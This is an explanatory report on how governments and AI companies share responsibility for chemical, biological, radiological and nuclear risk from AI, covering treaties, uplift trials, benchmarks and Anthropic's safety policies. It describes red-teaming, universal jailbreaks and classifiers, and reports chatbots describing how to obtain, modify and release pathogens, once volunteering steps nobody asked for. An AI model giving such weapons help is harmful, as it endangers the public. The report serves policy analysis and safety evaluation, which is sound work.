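# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from AI: how governments and AI companies divide the responsibility

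## CBRN weapons and the four decisions about AI

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people by poison, infection, radiation or nuclear explosion. States have restricted some of them since the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. They have mostly done so by controlling physical things: stocks of chemicals, samples of pathogens, uranium and plutonium, and the sites that handle them. An AI model is instead a store of knowledge, usually owned by a private company, and almost anyone may be able to question it. If a model can help someone build a weapon, somebody has to decide how much help is too much, test the model for it, choose protective measures, and decide whether the model goes on sale.

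### Four kinds of weapon, and what counts as help

The abbreviation covers weapons that have little in common.

| | Materials | Skill | Secret knowledge | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Toxic chemicals and their ingredients, many with civilian uses | Chemistry, and the safe handling of poisons | Little: most of the science is public | People near the release, at worst thousands |
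| Biological | Living agents or toxins | Laboratory practice that is hard to learn from a page | Little: most of the science is public | From a handful of people to a pandemic |
| Radiological | Radioactive sources from medicine and industry | Modest, though the material endangers its handlers | Little | Mainly contamination, cost and fear |
| Nuclear | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states produce | Large teams of specialists | A great deal: governments classify weapon designs | A city |

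Chemical weapons often injure within seconds or minutes, according to *Новата опасност*, a Bulgarian article from Vesti.bg relaying Deutsche Welle, while an infection may take days or weeks to appear and may spread from person to person in the meantime.

A chatbot can give advice but can't supply materials such as plutonium, so the danger from AI should be greatest where know-how is the main obstacle. By that reasoning, biology is the greatest concern, because skill is a larger obstacle there than material and the worst case is a pandemic. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a similar reason for its attention to biology, citing severe consequences and growing plausibility.

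Uplift is the usual term for the help an AI model gives a person beyond what they could do with other available tools, such as an internet search. A model provides no uplift if it only repeats a fact from a textbook the person has open. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum about an early attempt to measure it. The research institute RAND and the biosecurity firm Gryphon asked several teams of similar experience to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a leading language model and the others with only the internet. The teams with the model planned the operational side significantly better, but the scientific parts of the plans did not differ significantly. Casagrande called the result preliminary because so few teams took part, and said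 nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to settle the matter.

How much AI helps also depends on who is using it. Novices lack nearly everything, so a patient tutor that can spot mistakes may help them a lot, and they far outnumber virologists. One of Casagrande's colleagues, who had worked in a laboratory studying a dangerous virus, judged that models could already troubleshoot common problems with it at a postdoctoral level. A trained group already has the laboratory skill and gains most on subjects outside its members' training. A state has specialists, buildings and money, so it could gain speed, or something its own scientists would not have devised. In comments on draft US guidance in June 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security drew on a distinction that fits these cases: AI may widen access to information, widen access to hands-on expertise, or raise the ceiling of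 what anyone can do, which a trial with novices cannot detect.

Trained users are also the hardest to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of requests from working scientists, which the news site Common Dreams relayed. Anthropic said it had blocked requests related to a project planned for a military institute, and that a researcher working on bird flu got only clerical help from its weakest models. But it had found no concrete case of a scientist with harmful intent, and it acknowledged that the work might lead to vaccines or cures.

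### Treaties, licences and secrets

Before AI, states divided the work among themselves by type of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to make or keep biological weapons. It has 189 members, by Vesti.bg's count, and a small support unit in Geneva that services its meetings, but no standing body that inspects laboratories. Governments opened talks on a binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks halted in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, acknowledges the convention's reputation for weakness but credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread.

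The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has verified the destruction of declared stockpiles and inspects civilian chemical plants.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bind states, and each member must pass laws that stop people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids. The BWC sets no further requirements for industry, so a biotechnology company's duties depend on its own government. Under the CWC, a company that handles listed chemicals above set quantities must also report them to a national authority, which passes declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the company may have to admit inspectors.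 A company that trains AI models has no comparable duty under either treaty, because it makes no listed chemicals and keeps no pathogens. National laws against helping a weapons programme apply to it as they do to anyone, but they do not by themselves require a company to test a product before selling it.

Besides the treaties, countries have their own controls. In the United States, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the federal health or agriculture authorities, and the staff who handle them must pass a security check. Britain has a comparable list of controlled pathogens. Nuclear weapons are the most tightly controlled. International inspectors account for nuclear material in most countries, and the nuclear powers keep weapon designs secret by law. An AI company whose staff are not allowed to see these secrets therefore cannot easily tell whether its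 model has come close to reproducing one.

### What the treaty bodies have done about AI

The OPCW acted first. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture joined an expert meeting there in April 2024, according to AiXist (2025), a campaigning consortium. A conference in Rabat followed that October, and a working group on AI started on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March with 16 recommendations. The group found that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals, and that automated laboratories could change the traditional signs of weapons work. But half of its recommendations concern the OPCW's own software, staff and training, such as a system for processing declarations, a secure chatbot and simulated plants where inspectors can practise. The recommendations that concern companies are mild.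 The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of vendors whose AI tools plan chemical syntheses, with special attention to tools that the public can use without verification, and to "attempt to raise awareness" among those vendors. It also wants a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. None of the 16 recommendations would require developers to test a model or withhold one.

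Even so, the recommendations are only advice to states. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, Germany welcomed the report and the creation of a post for an AI adviser at the OPCW (Korczynski, 2026). India (2026) merely took note of the recommendations and looked forward to consultations among states on how to carry them out.

The BWC has no standing scientific board that could write such a report. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested the OPCW's board, whose 25 members serve in a personal capacity, as one possible model. A working group that BWC members set up in 2022 is considering a mechanism for scientific advice, among other subjects. The group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened its August 2026 session by citing recent reports that AI had helped to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and he warned of a gap between such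 abilities and states' capacity to govern them. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates spent the week on wording and made some headway on the science mechanism, but remained far apart on controls over the transfer of biological materials and technology.

The session ended with a brief procedural report, as had those in December 2025 and February 2026. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text formally or informally. But the group works by consensus, and agreement on a paragraph does not commit any state until all states accept the whole document. The group had five working days left, 7–11 December 2026, before reporting to a review conference in 2027. Meyer told delegates that the 2027 conference might have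 to put some decisions into effect immediately, because a process that only started there could have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality. The Geneva talks are weak evidence for his view, because delegates there argue mostly about trade, money and procedure and hardly at all about AI. Still, the Biological Weapons Convention is not equipped to set danger levels for AI models, because it still has no scientific advisory body.

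### How the companies came to hold the first line

While the treaty bodies were still organising meetings, Anthropic approached Gryphon Scientific to test its models for biological weapons risk. Gryphon, which began work with AI developers in February 2023, wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon. Its staff asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier did significantly worse, and Casagrande concluded that the next generation would make fewer errors.

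In the spring of 2023 Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took his findings to the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that he brought a small black box of a dozen test tubes, whose contents could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chemist's blog post, *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), reproduces more of the Bloomberg article, which states that Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government, that Claude had suggested the pathogen, and that the MIT professor Kevin Esvelt had helped to obtain synthetic DNA for it. Accounts differ on which chatbot was used, as MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes Esvelt putting his questions to ChatGPT.

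Chemjobber argued that loose DNA proves very little and that a would-be attacker would learn more from a university library. This is a fair criticism of the test tubes, whose contents were not infectious without skilled laboratory work. It is weaker against Gryphon's results, although those measured the accuracy of answers and not whether a real person could act on them. For the division of responsibility, the order of events matters more than the test tubes: a company commissioned the test, its contractor found the problem, and officials heard about it with the company's permission.

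On 21 July 2023, leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI went to the White House, where President Biden presented their voluntary commitments. There was no penalty for breaking them. The commitments covered testing, as The Washington Times (2023) reported, and included biological, chemical and radiological risks among those to test for before release.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and what the company will do to stay below it. Each also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The companies were to set the levels themselves, taking account of governments' views where appropriate. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction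 AI Security Gap*, guess that the companies acted out of both genuine concern and fear of legal liability. They also point out that, even with the pledges, companies and governments each lack information the other has. Companies lack the classified intelligence that would show who is trying to build which weapons, while governments lack data on suspicious users and a full understanding of the models.

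### The four decisions

Four decisions stand between a trained model and its users, and each can fall to a different body.

1. Setting the threshold means stating how much ability makes a model dangerous. A company might write, for instance, that any model able to guide a science graduate through the making of a known biological weapon needs stronger protection.
2. Testing the model means finding out whether it has reached that level. Gryphon's repeated questions to Anthropic's models were a test of this sort.
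3. Choosing the safeguards means deciding what will stop misuse of the model or theft of it. A developer might train the model to refuse certain requests, which was the purpose of a list of misuse scenarios that Gryphon drew up for Anthropic with more than 20 biosecurity experts.
4. Deciding on release means settling who gets the model, and when. With worrying results in hand, a developer could sell the model to everybody, offer it only to laboratories it has vetted, or keep it back.

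Whoever makes one of these decisions limits what those making the others can do. A strict threshold achieves little if the test is easy to pass, and a tester with no say over release can only report what it finds. Under the pledges of 2023 and 2024, the companies kept all four decisions, though they could hire or invite outsiders to help.

### Pandemics first, or every weapon

Specialists disagree about which dangers should have thresholds. The disagreement surfaced in 2024, when the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance for generative AI that listed "CBRN Information" among 12 categories of risk. The Johns Hopkins center objected that the label was too broad, because it covered general facts about anthrax that add little to anyone's ability to do harm, and too narrow, because it missed a laboratory robot that could make a pathogen without giving its owner any information. Since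 organisations have limited resources for assessing risk, the center wanted them to start with two kinds of model: those that make it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, and those that make it much easier to create new pathogens able to start a pandemic.

Hersman and Nelson see the opposite fault. They argue that companies and their advisers have focused on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglected states, organised groups and every weapon that does not spread by itself. Companies learn little about chemical weapons from a test for pandemic viruses, because the technical steps differ, yet some publish results only for pandemic viruses. They add that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a system designed to detect only catastrophic threats would miss the early warning. Their article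 names no company and gives no figures, so the extent of the neglect is hard to judge. Others also take a broad view of the threat. Casagrande's workshops produced scenarios ranging from ecosystem collapse to the crippling of the bioeconomy, and Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures under the BWC must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

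The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both want the different kinds of weapon treated separately, and the Johns Hopkins center, which claims expertise only in biology, offered its two risks as a starting point, not a complete list. They differ over which mistake they fear more. A wide definition of danger uses up scarce testing time and leads to more refusals for toxicologists and vaccine researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's. Supporters of a narrow definition accept that a model might help with an attack that kills hundreds or thousands, because worse attacks are possible.

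## A laboratory trial of novices, and what such evidence can settle

The most direct way to find out whether an AI model has reached a threshold for biological weapons is to put untrained people in a laboratory, give some of them the model, and count how many succeed. Until 2025, published attempts were short or involved ten people at most. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran an eight-week trial with 153 people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026 ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, paid part of the cost and had a representative on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

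### What the novices managed

Four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Staff supplied a laboratory, materials and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The people judging the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

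The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2% of that group), compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The AI group usually did a little better on individual tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates of 69% with AI against 55% without for growing cells, 18% against 12% for producing the virus, and 16% against 18% for assembling DNA. Chance could plausibly account for each of these differences. The AI group led more consistently on partial progress, at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored. Because so few people had finished, the team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62,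 and a value below 1 would mean that AI lowers the chance of success. The team devised this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

Most specialists had expected higher completion rates. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 16% and 8%, though the groups were too small for a firm ranking.

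### How large a trial would have to be

There were only nine successes in total, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, which 75 people in each group would have been enough to tell apart. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

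The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows what a better trial would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317 people.

That is roughly 320 in each group, more than four times as many as took part. About 250 in each group would be enough with the one-sided test the team used, which looks only for improvement. Giving participants more time could help as much as recruiting more of them. If they had long enough for a fifth of the internet group to succeed, about 80 in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of that success rate.

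The trial therefore can't show that the models of 2025 were safe. It makes a very large effect unlikely, but its margin of error still includes the ratio of 2.25 (27 to 12) implied by the forecasters' median predictions. A real attacker might also have far more time than the 156 hours participants got, and more practice with chatbots.

A large effect would not have proved danger either, because participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything in secret. They also did not have to combine the tasks into one project, and the virus they used cannot reproduce on its own. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an estimate of the worst case or as a sign that novices could set up a working laboratory.

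### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Sceptics have a good explanation for the result. Biological work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and seeing it go wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, who says that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories from cold war weapons programmes, adds that a person who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. On this view, the internet had already made most of the information easy to get, and a chatbot does little to overcome the obstacles that remain.

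Several details of the trial support them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group lost confidence in its chatbots, while the internet group grew more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

But the participants' conversations and notebooks weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose which of the supplied pieces to join and how. They could do this entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56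 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

That figure probably overstates the novices' manual skill, since those who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with. The distinction still matters for any forecast, because a new model can improve the advice novices get but not their manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, but they compared only the quality of the advice, and nobody carried out the corrected advice in a laboratory.

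The published laboratory evidence on novices still covers only models from 2025. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. Luca Righetti, who helped run the first trial, explains the delay in an essay for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and selling it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti suggests running a trial every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. He accepts that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model that anyone can download.

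Hindustan Times points out that making components of a biological weapon to show that AI helps people build one would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, so filling the remaining gaps in the evidence will probably require governments.

### Questions, plans and transcripts

Companies mostly rely on faster evidence. The easiest kind of test to run is a set of questions with known answers. The widely used Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took and novices with AI scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Novices with AI thus scored far below AI alone, though some of that gap may come from newer models.

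Novices have also shown much more uplift on computer tasks than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the Active Site trial with a study of eight sets of computer tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two results are compatible because a model can do much of the thinking in a computer task but cannot do the physical work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among works noting that there is little research on how test scores translate into laboratory performance.

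Question sets also become less informative over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. Newer tests are closer to real work. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, asked nine models to adapt published laboratory procedures as working scientists had done. The best, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34% and 47%. A model with even the best score could still make serious mistakes in ordinary biology, but the score doesn't show whether a novice would notice them.

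Red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, covers the trained users whom a novice trial leaves out. Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better procedures for complex virology with its models than with the internet alone, but every procedure contained an error that would have made it fail. In another exercise, experts planned a catastrophic attack with Anthropic's Mythos model, and reviewers found flaws in even the best plans. Trained people should be better than novices at catching such errors. Joe Torres, another senior author of the Active Site trial, says the field still lacks good data on whether the people models help most are experienced biologists or those who are simply good at using AI.

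The most public evidence came from chatbot transcripts, which the New York Times reported on in April 2026 after receiving them from scientists who test models for AI companies. According to a summary of the article by the local news site SFist, several widely available chatbots had described how to obtain genetic material, modify pathogens and release them in public places. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one of them gave steps he had not requested, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." The company behind that chatbot added safeguards after his test, but Relman thought them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards.

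A single transcript can show that a safeguard failed, but the transcripts can't show uplift, because nobody repeated the exercise with a search engine, and because an expert asked the questions and recognised which answers were good. The companies' reply is also incomplete. Even if the facts are all public, a novice may need months to find, order and connect them, and help with that work is also uplift.

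### A pass mark for uplift

These results are hard to compare because the studies define a novice, a task and a meaningful difference differently. In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights proposed a common method in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The method fixes in advance who counts as a novice, which attacks the test covers, and how much improvement counts as "material uplift".

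The trial had 527 participants, most of whom had taken some relevant college courses but had no degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for one type of attack, on paper only. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only a search engine, and others began with a search engine and revised their plans with the model on a second day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Uplift counts as material only if there is an improvement on at least one measure both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Each improvement must be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale.

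The method adds criteria, including whether the model teaches at an expert's level and whether the resulting plans look likely to work. A model exceeds the overall threshold only if it meets every criterion.

| Type of attack | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon (pass mark) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | No |
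| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | Yes |
| Nuclear* | 26% | 8% (17%) | No |

*For nuclear attacks, the percentages in the third column concern acquiring and smuggling the material.

In response to the radiological result, the developers added training data and updated the content filter, and the model fell below the threshold in a second round of testing. The comparison across weapons is valuable because most earlier studies covered only biology. It also shows that expert-sounding instruction proves little by itself, since the chemical plans had the most of it and showed no material uplift.

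The pass marks need more scrutiny. Gupta and colleagues based those in the third column on how often attackers in past plots succeeded in using their weapon, not on how much harm a success would do. Attackers used their weapon in 55% of recorded chemical plots but in only three of 42 radiological ones, so the radiological pass mark is 7%. A plan with a 23% chance of delivery therefore counts as alarming for a radiological weapon but would count as reassuring for a chemical one.

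Other choices come from the companies' own safety frameworks. The method excludes trained people because most frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables novices. It also requires that a model help people succeed reliably, a condition that Gupta and colleagues found stated explicitly for CBRN weapons only in Amazon's framework. Since a model must meet all the criteria, each added criterion makes a finding of danger less likely. An outside body could run the same test with stricter pass marks, but here the developer and its partner both set the pass marks and ran the test.

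### From uplift to acceptable risk

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave two further steps. One is to estimate how much that uplift raises the chance of a disaster. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

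The remaining step is to decide whether that increase is tolerable. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, an extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 more expected deaths in the year. Someone would have to weigh those deaths against the vaccines and treatments that the same models might speed up, and would be deciding for people who had no part in the choice. Biologists and statisticians have no special authority to make that judgement.

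The burden of proof also matters. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices work towards a biological weapon. A company that waited for a trial to show statistically significant uplift could have done nothing in response to the same evidence. Righetti advises companies to decide in advance which results would trigger stronger safeguards, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

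## Anthropic and OpenAI: companies that set and apply their own thresholds

Safety frameworks follow the same idea as Righetti's advice to settle the triggers in advance. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was based on what Anthropic called if-then commitments, which required the company to bring in stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of ability, for example in biology. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. By the summer of 2025, each company had a model that it could not confidently place below its own threshold.

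### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. According to its report on the decision, a model reached the threshold in force at the time if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education acquire, make or use CBRN weapons. A model that reached the threshold needed the protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had released all earlier Claude models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from opportunistic thieves.

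Anthropic concluded that it could no longer show Opus 4 to be well below the threshold. Under its policy, this was enough to require the higher level, even though Anthropic had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold. The evidence came from Anthropic's own tests and from outside experts. Anthropic's *System card* for the model covers trials of how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, red-teaming by experts, virology problems and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the tasks used as proxies for weapons work. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, described the worry as "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber. He added that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the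 model was risky.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it works only if Anthropic admits its doubt, and nobody outside the company could have made it do so.

Anthropic's new safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check questions and answers in real time and block those that would help with a CBRN weapon. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get a model to give long chains of dangerous help. Anthropic did not try to stop people from extracting single facts that anyone can look up. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For instance, two people had to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data slowed the transfer of so large a file out of the company's systems.

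ASL-3 security was meant to withstand sophisticated criminals and terrorists. On 14 May, shortly before the launch, Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger from novices comes from many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is fair, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and it needed no outsider's agreement to do so.

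### A pledge to pause that now depends on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic removed this commitment from the rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet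 arisen".

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model could cross both weapons thresholds without triggering either promise. Anthropic does promise to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, and says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too.

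The argument from competition is strongest when several companies have models of similar ability, because a pause by Anthropic changes little if a rival already sells equally useful help without a filter. The argument is much weaker when Anthropic is ahead. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The risk from a model like that depends mostly on Anthropic's own decision about release, whatever its competitors do.

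The rewrite also changed what a threshold triggers. Earlier versions tied each level of ability to a defined set of safeguards, an approach Anthropic now thinks is too rigid for future models. Anthropic instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. The 2025 threshold covered radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current policy has no threshold for them. Anthropic does have a separate filter for nuclear questions, which it built with the US government.

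### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes, records that Anthropic thought its Mythos Preview model had probably crossed this threshold by April 2026.

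CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. It considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets that team do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, when in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 they would have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

That wording dates from 26 May 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the previous version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Anthropic (2026) said in its log of revisions that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern".

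Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These findings are consistent under the new wording, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist it lacks. They would have been harder to reconcile under the old wording, at least regarding ability. Anthropic may have changed the threshold to suit the model, or it may have discovered through close testing that its definition was poor. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the same is true of the May 2025 amendment.

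The finding had limited practical effect. For a model past CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on early detection. It had already widened the range for Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions blocked. As with Opus 4, the company applied stronger protection than its formal finding required.

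Proving that a model has crossed CB-2 would be hard, because a direct test would mean asking a team to design and spread a new weapon. Anthropic has to infer the answer from partial tasks and expert opinion, and its confidence is limited. According to an article that Webull, a trading platform, carried in August, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

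### Who signs, and who can check

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own specialists assess the risk and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. A report needs the approval of the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky.

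At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

An outside review of a report's substance is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. "Highly capable" refers to AI research, so a finding about weapons never triggers this review by itself. The trust can also ask for a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) noted that the trust had not asked for one for the August report and thought that it should next time. The policy's terms for these reviews are good because reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see nearly everything, and can publish criticism.

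The August report also gives an example of a failure that outsiders would have struggled to find. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models to help improve them. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed the safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the novice attackers that CB-1 covers. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert reached anyone.

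Anthropic later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review every message people had sent in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming. According to Webull, the company found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

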